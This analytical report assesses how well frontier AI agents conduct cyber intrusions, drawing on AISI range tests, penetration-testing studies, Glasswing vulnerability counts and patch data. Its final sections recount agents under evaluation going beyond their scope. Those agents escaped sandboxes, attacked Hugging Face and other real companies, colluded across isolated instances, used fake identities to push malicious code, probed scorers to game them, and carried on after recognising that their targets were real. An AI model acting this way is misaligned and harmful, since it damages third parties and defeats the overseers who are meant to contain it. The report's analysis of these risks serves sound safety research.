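| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6 Astra also had a twelfth run, which an infrastructure fault cut short. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which made the headlines, took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median cost is a better guide to what an attacker would pay, though even the older model's $429 is a small sum for access to a company's research.

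The median GPT-6.2 Astra run used 73.1 million tokens, according to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), so AISI must have allowed at least that many per run. The fastest run cost $50, which would have bought roughly 22 million tokens at the median run's price of about $2.30 per million.

Some press coverage compared the five hours with the five months AISI had spent on the range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the first figure is the time taken to pass a test and the second is the time taken to build it. The result also doesn't extend the time-horizon curve, because AISI cannot say precisely how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones.

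AISI put more weight on how the agents worked. The agents formed hypotheses about the systems they faced, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI calls this "original and experimental security research" and had not seen it in its earlier ranges. Agents that can do such research threaten even organisations that have already dealt with the known weaknesses, which are the organisations least at risk from agents that only recombine known methods.

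In August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached its "Critical" level. One criterion for that level is that a model can devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. AISI thinks the Zero Energy results support the "Critical" rating for both Astra models.

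Twelve successes in twelve attempts are statistically compatible with a true success rate as low as about 74%. All twelve attempts were against the same network, which is a bigger source of uncertainty. GPT-6 Astra, which solved Zero Energy in every completed run, failed about 40% of the time on Irregular's scenarios. The two tests differ in many ways, but a perfect record on one network clearly does not guarantee success on another.

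The contrast with GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, may also make progress look faster than it is. Sol is OpenAI's cheaper line, so the comparison is partly between a smaller product and a larger one. AISI notes that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting. Still, AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer". The institute has raised its forecasts repeatedly this year and sees no sign that the acceleration is slowing.

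### Conditions that favoured the agents

AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", since better scaffolds, larger budgets or a human steering the agent could all improve them. That is a fair description of the models' skill, but several conditions of the test made the agents' work easier, so a criminal might do worse against a real company.

AISI ran the models without the safeguards that OpenAI applies to the public versions. OpenAI told The Guardian that AISI had tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, and that the public release came with tighter limits on higher-risk cyber help and extra vetting for customers who want broader access. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to bypass such limits, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

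Those figures are for individual requests, but in a 15-hour intrusion the model has to keep complying throughout. An attacker who gets past one refusal may meet another later, or lose the account. Because the test ran without safeguards, its result is much weaker evidence of what someone with an ordinary account could do, but it is no weaker for an attacker who has a similarly skilled model without safeguards.

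The configuration error let the agents reach internal systems that AISI had meant to block at the start. They still had no login details, but AISI says they effectively started as an attacker who already had a foothold. The result is therefore poor evidence about whether an agent can get into such a network from outside.

The test is still good evidence of what an agent can do once it has a foothold. GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantage and still failed every time, so the error alone was not enough to take over the network. Attackers can also get a foothold in other ways, such as tricking an employee, and then leave the rest to an agent. Specialists had built this small network to be secure and experts had reviewed its design, yet it still had an unintended opening. A company network that different people have been changing for 15 years probably has several.

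Thesis9 reports that the next version of Zero Energy will have two starting points, one outside the network and one with an existing foothold. Comparing the two success rates should show how much the error helped.

Other differences from real companies are harder to weigh. Zero Energy is small and has no cloud services, real users or forgotten old systems, which AISI acknowledges is unusual today. A larger network would take longer to search but would offer more weaknesses, and old systems and hurried users generally help an intruder, so a typical company that has neglected its security is probably an easier target than Zero Energy. The test is weak evidence of how easy it would be to break into companies that keep most of their data and logins in the cloud.

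Zero Energy lacked some protection that a well-run company may have. Its machines had no security updates from September 2026 or later, so they were at least ten weeks behind when AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. AISI had also turned off a built-in Windows protection that did not work well in the simulation. Zorz lists both among AISI's own caveats. These gaps matter most for the few organisations that install updates within days and use every available protection, since many others are ten weeks behind on some updates.

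### Nobody watching

None of the three ranges has an active defender. In The Last Ones, agents aren't penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. Zero Energy has security software that responds automatically, but no person or AI system investigates its alerts, so setting them off has no consequence beyond what the software blocks. The tests therefore can't show whether the agents could have avoided detection, kept their access once someone started to remove them, or done serious damage on a live network.

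AISI's way of working makes it hard to include human defenders. In the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a staff member explains that AISI chose automated tests early on because it often has only a short time with a new model before release. It tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November. The twelve runs had a median length of 15.4 hours and would not have fit into four days one after another, so some must have run at the same time. A human security team would have had to watch several intrusions at once, day and night, and treat each as if it were the first.

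An AI defender would fit such a schedule better. In April, AISI said it would build ranges with active monitoring, security software on individual machines and real-time incident response. Zero Energy has the security software, but nobody responds to incidents there.

Irregular's evasion exercises are the closest available test of stealth. GPT-6 Astra did barely better on them than GPT-5.6 Sol, although it had improved greatly at longer operations. This suggests stealth has improved less than the models' other skills. But these are single exercises, and an agent may behave more quietly on a whole network if its instructions give it a reason to, which the agents in AISI's ranges did not have.

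The effect of an active defender would depend heavily on how long the agent needs. Suppose, for illustration, that a defender has a fixed chance each hour of noticing and removing the agent, and that the agent would otherwise always succeed. The table gives the agent's chance of finishing before it is removed, using the times from Zero Energy.

| Chance of removal in each hour | GPT-6 Astra, median run (42.6 hours) | GPT-6.2 Astra, median run (15.4 hours) | GPT-6.2 Astra, fastest run (5.3 hours) |
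|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 11% | 45% | 76% |
| 20% | Below 0.01% | 3% | 31% |

On these assumptions, the newer model's extra speed quadruples its chances against a slow defender, even if it makes as much noise per hour as the older model. The stronger defender stops nearly all median-length runs by either model. The lack of a security team in the tests therefore seriously limits the result, but less so as agents get faster. The calculation also gives defenders a fixed hourly chance of success, whereas real defenders may miss an intruder for weeks or catch one in the first minute because it touched the wrong machine.

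Even against the stronger defender, an attacker would not need much money. At a 3% success rate, each success would take about 31 attempts. These would cost roughly $1,500 in total at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost per hour, because the defender would end most of them within a few hours. A criminal with a foothold in many companies could accept that many failures, but against a single target the first failed attempt would alert the defenders.

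Many organisations have staff watching their networks only during office hours. If staff leave at 6 p.m. and return at 9 a.m., the network is unattended for 15 hours, almost exactly as long as GPT-6.2 Astra's median run. GPT-6 Astra's 42.6 hours would fit into a weekend.

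## Tests on real software and live systems

AISI's ranges resemble company networks, but no company depends on them. Real organisations run third-party software on networks that have grown over years of use. Researchers have tested agents on such networks with the owners' permission, and software makers have used models to search their own products for flaws.

The meaning of a test result depends on what the test counts as success. Finding a flaw means establishing that a program or network has a weakness, while exploiting it means using that weakness to do something useful to an attacker. Many real flaws can't be exploited because another protection blocks the attack or because outsiders can't reach the faulty part. To complete an intrusion, an attacker also needs a target running an unpatched version of the software and a way to get from the first machine to data or systems worth having.

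Finding many new flaws is weak evidence that an agent can complete an attack path, because a model can be good at the first and poor at the second, and an intruder may not need a new flaw at all. It is much better evidence if an agent gets from an ordinary account to other people's data on a real system, even if it used only familiar kinds of weakness.

### Agents against professional testers

Organisations pay penetration testers to break into their systems and report how they did it. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) compared ten of these professionals with AI agents on a large university's computer science network, which had about 8,000 machines in daily use. Participants got a student-level account. The professionals worked for up to ten hours, and the researchers counted only what each agent submitted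 in its first ten hours. They scored each valid finding on its severity and the technical skill it required.

The strongest agent was ARTEMIS, a scaffold the researchers built. A supervising model assigns tasks to several sub-agents at once, and a separate step checks each finding before submission. One version used OpenAI's GPT-5 throughout, and the other used a mix of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

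| Place out of 15 | Participant | Submissions | Valid | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Professional | 13 | 100% | About $60 |
| 2 | ARTEMIS, mixed models | 11 | 82% | $59 |
| 3 | Professional | 8 | 100% | About $60 |
| 7 | ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 11 | 55% | $18 |
| 11 | Codex, GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | – |
| 14 | CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 57% | – |
| 15 | CyAgent, GPT-5 | 5 | 80% | – |

The study's figure for what a professional normally costs is $60 an hour. Its abstract mentions both ARTEMIS's second place and a price of $18 an hour, but the version that came second cost $59 an hour, almost as much as a professional. The $18 version came seventh, and nearly half of its reports were wrong.

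The agents compare better on cost per valid finding. Over ten hours, each valid finding cost about $66 for the mixed version and $30 for the GPT-5 version. The professionals averaged 6.9 valid findings each, or about $87 per finding at $60 an hour. These figures leave out the time spent weeding out false reports, and eight of the ten professionals submitted no false reports. False reports are a bigger nuisance to a defender, who has to check them all, than to an attacker, who can try something else.

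The agents and the humans also missed different things. Eight of the ten professionals found a serious flaw that they could reach only through a graphical interface, but ARTEMIS missed it. ARTEMIS got into an old server that the professionals abandoned when their browsers would not open its page. With hints, the GPT-5 version found each of four flaws it had missed, so Lin and colleagues think it had more trouble recognising a promising weakness than exploiting one. It also tended to report a finding and move on, which would be a serious handicap in an actual intrusion, whereas the best professionals used a finding to get deeper into the network.

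The choice of scaffold made a large difference on the live network. GPT-5 outranked five of the professionals when it ran in ARTEMIS, two when it ran in OpenAI's Codex and none when it ran in CyAgent, an earlier research scaffold. Yet on Cybench's capture-the-flag tasks, GPT-5 scored almost the same in ARTEMIS (48.6%) as in CyAgent (45.9%), so short exercises can understate what a well-equipped attacker could do. Three other agents found nothing. Two refused the task, and one stalled while surveying the network.

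The university's IT staff knew about the test and approved actions they would otherwise have blocked, so the study can't show how ARTEMIS would fare against an active defender. Lin and colleagues also acknowledge that ten professionals are too few for firm statistical conclusions.

A year later, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reported a larger comparison in *Beyond Automation*, though on a purpose-built network. They paired 40 testers by experience and gave one tester in each pair an AI agent. Every tester had eight hours to get as far as possible into the network, which had a few machines facing the internet and the rest behind them. The researchers also let the agent work alone once.

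| | 20 testers without AI | 20 testers with AI | Agent alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average findings | 5.6 | 15.3 | 22 |
| Average score | 27 | 66 | 76 |
| Found a weakness on an internal machine | 3 | 13 | No |
| Tried targets outside the permitted scope | 2 | 15 | Yes, 73 times |

By number of findings, the lone agent beat the average of both groups. But all 22 of its findings were on the outer machines, and it never got a foothold on an internal one. A tally of findings alone would hide the fact that three of the unaided testers got further into the network than the agent did. (The highest individual score, 158, also went to a tester without AI.)

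A single failed run is weak evidence that agents can't get inside alone. If the agent were as good as the testers it helped, 65% of whom got inside, it would still fail a single run 35% of the time. Yu and colleagues also used DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which was not among the strongest models of late 2026. They chose it partly because it rarely refused authorised work.

The result for testers with AI is more relevant to near-term risk, because a criminal can direct an agent too. But the testers did not save much of their own time. Each intervened about 57 times, or once every eight or nine minutes, for a total of 1,131 interventions. An attacker who has to intervene that often can't run hundreds of intrusions a week, though each intrusion is more likely to make progress.

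### A copy of AISI's own cloud

Zero Energy had no cloud services. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week exercise that tested agents on a staging copy of AISI's own cloud research platform, a separate duplicate on which engineers try out changes. The copy had the same defences as the platform AISI's researchers use but no real data. The agents started with an ordinary researcher's access on one machine, and their goals were to gain further permissions, reach other researchers' data or take login credentials.

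AISI tried three methods. A coding agent read the platform's source code and reported weaknesses, an agent working alone explored the running system, and a security researcher directed an agent and approved each action before it ran.

Having the model read the source code produced the most reports of serious flaws and the most false alarms. Many of the flaws were less serious than reported, or another part of the system already prevented anyone from exploiting them. Only AISI's most experienced engineers could sort them out, so this method took the most human time, even though it was the easiest to start.

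The lone agent and the directed agent both found a serious flaw in how the platform kept its users apart. Exploiting it took five steps, which together let an ordinary user reach other people's work and data without those people doing anything. AISI's engineers could follow the route once they saw it, but they thought a routine review would probably have missed it. One model found it for under £150 in tokens (about $200), close to the cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy.

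Every model AISI used found something worth fixing, and different models suited different methods. Only the most capable ones chained several flaws to reach data they had no permission to see. AISI doesn't name the models or give the number of attempts, so the £150 is the cost of one success and can't be read as an average that includes failures. But the whole project used less than £1,000 in tokens, so failed attempts can't have added much.

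Unlike the ranges, this exercise also tested monitoring that a real organisation relies on. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the lone agent's activity as a security event, so an organisation with only basic alerting may not detect an agent. A more advanced system, which scans the cloud environment and has sensors on the machines, flagged some of the agents' more aggressive behaviour, including repeated attempts to take on other credentials and unexpected network traffic. AISI doesn't report whether the advanced system flagged the five-step route, or how long a person would have taken to respond.

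AISI's agents had advantages that an outside attacker lacks. They began with a legitimate researcher's access, and nobody would cut them off after an alert. The coding agent could also read private source code, though an outside attacker can do the same where an organisation publishes its code. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a month in which nine UK government organisations used models to search code that was already public. They made 407 findings for £13,000 in tokens, about £32 each. A few were critical, including one that would have let an outsider run commands on a system that helps build a government service.

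Some of the 407 were already known and contained by other protections, and the organisations found no sign that anyone had exploited them. The teams fixed all the critical ones. A related British project, Project DROMOS, has gone beyond public code. Martin reports that it began as a four-week pilot, moved into live government systems and found hundreds of potential problems, some of them critical.

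### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Far more evidence about real software comes from Claude Mythos Preview, the first model to finish The Last Ones. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations access to it through Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar models. Anthropic said at the launch that the model had already found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser. By late May, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

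The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and reached different conclusions about finding flaws and exploiting them. Its *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about 15 cyber benchmarks, most of which measure exploitation, into a single index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Mythos Preview also solved nearly everything in Cybench, while ARTEMIS had solved just under half about six months earlier.

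Some of the benchmarks behind the jump use flaws from real software. ExploitGym, for example, has 898 flaws, including some from Chrome's JavaScript engine and the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs many of the world's servers. But the model gets a description of each flaw, and the test switches off standard protections. A high score therefore shows skill at exploiting flaws, but doesn't show that the model could find them or get past those protections.

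Epoch AI was less sure about the gain in finding flaws. Serious flaws recorded at 21 notable organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing came with up to $100 million in free usage. Older models might have found many of the same flaws in a search on that scale, so the budget could explain as much of the rise as the model's skill does.

The best check comes from curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Its developers had already run several AI scanners over the code. Mythos Preview then produced five reports, only one of which identified a flaw, and that flaw was of low severity. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already good at finding flaws, and that the new model's advantage was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and judged severity better.

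Other evidence supports the first of those advantages better than the second. Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. Reviewers, nearly all from outside security firms, checked 1,752 findings the model had rated high or critical. They confirmed 90.6% as real flaws but only 62.4% as high or critical. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared findings that both Claude and the software's maintainers had rated. Claude put 91.5% of them in the top two severity categories, compared with 51.3% for the maintainers.

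Repairs have lagged far behind discoveries. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public record on 2 November, of which the record marked 217 as fixed. About 1,650 others duplicated flaws that somebody else had reported. Anthropic's figures don't all agree. A later tally, in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026), covers 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects, with 629 confirmed as patched. Most are still open on either count, partly because a person has to check each finding before reporting it and because volunteers maintain much of this software. Some of these volunteers asked Anthropic to slow down.

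VulnCheck calls the fix rate a failure and considers the danger exaggerated, since attackers had used only two of the 442 published flaws it could trace to Anthropic. That is a fair point against the more dramatic claims made for the model, but it offers security teams little reassurance. An attacker with a comparable model could still find the unfixed flaws, and the 442 don't include the thousands of findings that Anthropic hasn't made public.

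Anthropic sells the model, its partners received free usage, and VulnCheck sells information about vulnerabilities, so none of them is neutral. Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, objects that Anthropic withholds the details outsiders would need to check its claims. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold details of unfixed flaws, but outsiders still can't check the claims without them. Organisations also have more reason to announce a dramatic discovery than a week in which a model found nothing, so published cases probably make the models look more dependable than they are. The curl result is valuable partly because disappointing results are so seldom published.

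### Record patch volumes

Patches are harder to dismiss as publicity because a software maker has to repair each flaw. *Patch Tuesday 2026* (2026), from the small technology outlet KBY Technologies, counts the flaws Microsoft published in its own products during the first eleven months of each year.

| January to November | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws published | 1,178 | 5,552 |
| Rated critical | 149 | 628 |
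| Marked by Microsoft as exploited | 23 | 21 |
| Microsoft flaws added to the US government's list of exploited flaws | 38 | 41 |

Most of the increase came after June. *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (Krebs, 2026) reports that Microsoft credits AI with helping to find and fix so many vulnerabilities. Microsoft sells AI products and may have an interest in saying this, but other developers have seen the same surge. The Linux kernel project fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month this autumn.

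These volumes are strong evidence that AI can find flaws in the software organisations run, at a scale human researchers had never reached. They are weaker evidence of what attackers can do, because Microsoft's engineers can read source code unavailable to outsiders.

Attackers' use of flaws has barely changed, though the share of flaws Microsoft marked as exploited fell from one in 51 in 2025 to one in 264 in 2026. The 2026 share may rise, because 4,707 of that year's flaws appeared in July or later and attackers have had little time to use them. Attackers were already using one of the roughly 1,090 flaws in November's release. Greig (2026), in *Microsoft’s Patch Tuesday surpasses 1,000 bugs for second month in a row*, reports that the researcher who discovered that flaw had used Claude.

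Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative, which buys and reports newly found flaws, says the figures show only that attackers are using fewer zero-days (flaws they exploit before a fix exists), not that attacks have fallen (Otto, 2026, *Microsoft fixes over 1,000 vulnerabilities in November Patch Tuesday*). He thinks AI is better at working out what a patch repairs than at finding and exploiting flaws in software whose source code is private. If he is right, every patch Microsoft releases also helps attackers against customers who haven't installed it.

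The danger then falls mainly on organisations that update slowly. The NCSC already finds that even state-linked intruders often get in through flaws that had a patch available. By mid-November, a network with no updates since August, like Zero Energy's, had missed three of Microsoft's monthly releases, which contained 3,473 fixes in total. No single machine needs them all, and Windows installs its own fixes in one package. But Microsoft's email, database and document-sharing servers need separate updates, and somebody has to decide which to install first.

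## Agents that attacked outside targets during evaluations

Between April and July 2026, agents under test attacked outside organisations without their consent, whereas the network owners in the live-network studies had agreed to let the agents in. No evaluator had chosen these targets or planted a route into them, and the victims did not know that a test was under way. The incidents therefore show how agents perform against real systems in a way that planned tests cannot. They are a poor sample, though, because they come from a handful of test set-ups, several of them faulty, and most of the published accounts come from the organisations that ran the tests.

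### AISI's test and an open-source project

AISI ran seven models in a total of 122 runs to compare an existing cyber range with a new one. Internet access was allowed, and the developers' misuse filters were disabled. In 10 of the runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations outside the exercise. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used fake identities to press for its approval, but a human reviewer rejected the code. AISI has found no real-world harm from any of the 19 actions. However, it says harm was narrowly avoided in several cases, because alert people stopped the agent and no technical barrier would reliably have done so.

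Mythos 5 went out of scope in 9 of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35. The other five models stayed in scope in all 44 of their combined runs. The runs were not independent, so these figures don't measure how often each model would misbehave on its own. One agent left messages and working accounts on a public website, later agents found and used them, and most of the 19 actions were part of that sequence.

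The activity began on 25 July. AISI's security team noticed it on 28 July, when general monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system, and shut down every run within an hour. Nobody had set up monitoring for the evaluation itself. The incident is fairly weak evidence of capability, since the main attack failed, but better evidence of persistence.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Earlier the same month, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model on ExploitGym, the benchmark of real software flaws, with its usual safeguards disabled. Unlike AISI, OpenAI had not given the agents internet access, but they got online by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in a service that OpenAI provided for installing software.

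OpenAI says in its technical report that the agents then used login credentials left exposed online, together with further unknown flaws, to enter Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. In under 13 hours, they went from running commands in one small part of those systems to having administrator access across several groups of machines.

Hugging Face, the victim, published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before it knew whose agents had attacked it. The disclosure reports unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but no sign of tampering with public models and datasets. OpenAI adds that the agents copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion through monitoring that uses a language model to separate real signals from daily noise.

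OpenAI took longer. An internal team saw early signs in late May, when agents were leaving each other messages and reaching the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool traced suspicious activity to the evaluation, but the staff on call advised that the evaluation could continue. On 19 July an alert flagged agents' activity inside OpenAI's own network, and staff connected it to Hugging Face the next day. OpenAI knew it was running hacking tests and still took weeks to understand what was happening, which is discouraging for companies that have no reason to expect an agent.

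This incident comes closest to the missing test against an active defender, and the result is mixed. The agents had spread through several internal clusters over a weekend by the time Hugging Face contained them. OpenAI (2026) credits the company with stopping the activity. But an outside investigation by two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that the attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, so it is hard to know how far they would have got with more time. Hugging Face was also unusually exposed, because its business requires it to process files that strangers upload, which is how the agents got in.

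According to the same investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack. They reached milestones that no agent could have reached alone.

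An agent usually loses what it has learned when it restarts, but these agents left their discoveries where others could find them. As a result, hundreds of separate inference budgets worked somewhat like a single very large one.

The research model did most of the damage. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents, and describes it as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol agents reproduced one of the attacks and ran commands on a Hugging Face machine, but failed to get wider access from there. This fits with Sol's failure on Zero Energy. The gap between the two models also suggests that a developer can make a model considerably more dangerous without making it larger, though one incident isn't enough to separate the effect of the training from that of other differences between them.

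OpenAI first reported that the agents were looking for the test's answers. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they had concluded that a correct answer would not be enough to pass. That conclusion was wrong, and the attack did not improve their scores. A security team that considers only who would profit from attacking it would not have anticipated this motive.

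### Weak passwords and exposed credentials

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) identifies six runs in which Claude models got into the systems of three organisations, the earliest in April. All six involved exercises from Irregular. The prompt described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, which was false because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

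Google's Gemini had done much the same in May. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that it broke into three companies during another Irregular exercise, in which the fictional target had the same name as a real company. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) reports that Gemini took no information.

| Model | What it reached | What it did on signs that the target was real |
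|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | One company's credentials and a database with several hundred rows of production data | Continued in all four runs |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 15 systems that ran a malicious package it had published, then more of one security company's infrastructure | Reasoned that it was still in a simulation |
| Anthropic research model | One company's internet-facing application | Stopped |
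| Gemini | Protected systems at three companies | Stopped |

Meta's models also reached real systems. Sabin describes the incidents at the other developers as similar to Google's, but gives no details of what Meta's models reached or what harm followed.

Most of these intrusions took little skill. Anthropic says its models used basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords. Gemini guessed passwords in one case and found credentials in a public repository in the other two. Martin reports that most of the intrusions by models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta relied on basic methods, including the use of exposed credentials. The Hugging Face intrusion was the exception, as it used a chain of previously unknown flaws.

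These cases are good evidence about poorly defended companies but add little about well-defended ones. Anthropic's research model could not reach its intended target, so it scanned about 9,000 others and got into one. Criminals with no specific target work in much the same way. The agent stopped when it identified the company as real, whereas a criminal's agent would have continued down the list, so one in 9,000 isn't a success rate.

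The victims' failure to notice the attacks is more worrying than the techniques. When Anthropic published its account on 30 July, it had contacted two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything. A public software registry automatically removed Mythos 5's malicious package after about an hour, but 15 systems had already run it. Google's incidents became public only in September, four months after they happened.

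The public knows about these intrusions largely because developers kept complete records of their tests and reviewed them after OpenAI's disclosure. Criminals don't publish records of their attacks, so if an agent can break into a company unnoticed, counts of reported attacks will miss some of the successful ones.

### Impossible tasks and large budgets

OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, or 22%. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other were among those 198. On average, an unsolved task came up about 47 times as often as a solved one (0.93/198 divided by 0.07/700). Some of the 198 were probably impossible.

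OpenAI gave its agents different reasoning budgets, some far larger than its products offer, and agents with larger budgets were more likely to join the discussions.

An agent stops when it solves its task, but if the task is impossible, it will still have most of its tokens after the sensible approaches fail. If nothing rewards it for giving up, it starts trying things its operator never had in mind, which can include attacking outside targets. Suppose, for illustration, that an unsuccessful agent has a 0.1% chance of leaving its scope for every million tokens it uses. Its chance of having done so after n million tokens is then 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

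| Tokens used without success | Chance of leaving scope |
|---|---|
| 2.5 million | 0.25% |
| 50 million | 4.9% |
| 500 million | 39% |

The chance per token probably rises as an agent runs out of legitimate options, so long runs would be riskier than the table suggests. An evaluator who tests an agent at 2.5 million tokens could easily see nothing wrong.

OpenAI also found that training had encouraged this behavior. Some training tasks were broken, and the research model sometimes earned a reward by probing the surrounding systems for a workaround. Such probing became more common during one of the training runs that contributed to the model.

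This persistence is useful to an attacker because the agent looks for another way in when the first one fails. It also creates a second risk, that a company's own agent could become an intruder if it has real permissions and gets stuck on a hard task. AISI makes a similar point about capable agents inside organisations.

The cost of the Hugging Face attack is unclear. OpenAI says its models used a "substantial amount of inference compute" to get online, and Wijk and colleagues describe the agents' transcripts only as extremely long, because OpenAI withheld some of the figures. If each of the 700 agents had cost as much as GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy ($168), the total would have been about $118,000, but the real figure could be several times higher or lower. A criminal would waste less, because much of the agents' effort went into deceiving a scorer, but would also have to pay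 for failed attacks on other targets. The incident shows that agents could complete the chain against a real company, but the cost per success remains unknown.

### How much the set-ups explain

The evaluators had disabled safeguards, and some had left internet connections open or given the models false information. The agents may have only followed bad instructions in a badly built test. Anthropic leans towards this view of its own incidents, which it considers closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. It also says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour.

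There is good evidence that test conditions affect how often agents take unsanctioned actions. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises outside infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software from OpenAI's public products. In a number of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that no solution existed within the rules. Overall rates also varied enormously between tests. AISI found unsanctioned action in about one run in 12, while Anthropic found real intrusions in about one in 23,500.

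But AISI also found that agents went out of scope in some runs where they had the instructions they needed to solve the task as intended. Faulty prompts therefore don't fully explain the behaviour, though how much they contributed is unclear because AISI doesn't say how many such runs there were. A false belief about the internet doesn't explain Claude Opus 4.7's behaviour either, since it recognised in all four runs that it was attacking a real company and carried on. Some of OpenAI's agents noted that Hugging Face was probably out of bounds before joining in, while others refused for that reason. AISI has mixed evidence on what its agents believed and can't say when they understood that their actions were real.

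The set-ups probably explain most of why these agents attacked outsiders so often, but much less of why the attacks worked. A misleading prompt didn't cause the weak passwords or the flaws at Hugging Face. A criminal would tell the agent to attack anyway. As with Zero Energy, the missing safeguards don't weaken the evidence about what a criminal could do with a similar model that also lacks them.

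Newer models may not be better behaved. Anthropic saw it as a hopeful sign that its most recent model was the one that stopped, but cautioned that three incidents are little evidence. In AISI's September 2026 simulations, GPT-6 Astra took unsanctioned action more often than earlier OpenAI models, though none of the actions touched a real target. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* (Gooding) describes behaviour that resembles AISI's July incident.

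OpenAI says that, across its alignment tests as a whole, Astra tends to break security and safety rules less often than GPT-5.6 Sol does. Both results can be true, because a model can break rules less often on average but more often in one demanding kind of task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions, in a passage the company expanded six days after publication, that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. The result from the demanding setting is the safer guide for a company that gives an agent long, difficult work.

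### Consequences so far

AISI now requires evaluators to justify internet access and is building monitoring that can block an agent during a run. OpenAI shut down the research model and paused some training of models intended for release. In late August, OpenAI's largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, was still on hold. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations the day it found the first suspicious transcripts, and OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) also lists a temporary halt in training. Tighter containment should make such accidents rarer, but it also means fewer tests will include the open internet, which a real attacker always has.

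Two members of the US Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July and cited the Hugging Face incident as an example of the danger. The bill would require large developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models on a government order. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* notes that the bill's reporting requirement covers only incidents outside structured testing, so it might not have applied to the Hugging Face attack.

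The European Union may act sooner. In October, *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the EU's AI Office was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic, and that lawyers disagreed about whether the AI Act covers this kind of testing. Reuters (December 2026) reported that the two companies could expect investigations over the incidents they had disclosed. On 6 December, the European Commission was still assessing their replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Formal investigations could open this month and could lead to fines of up to 3% of annual sales.

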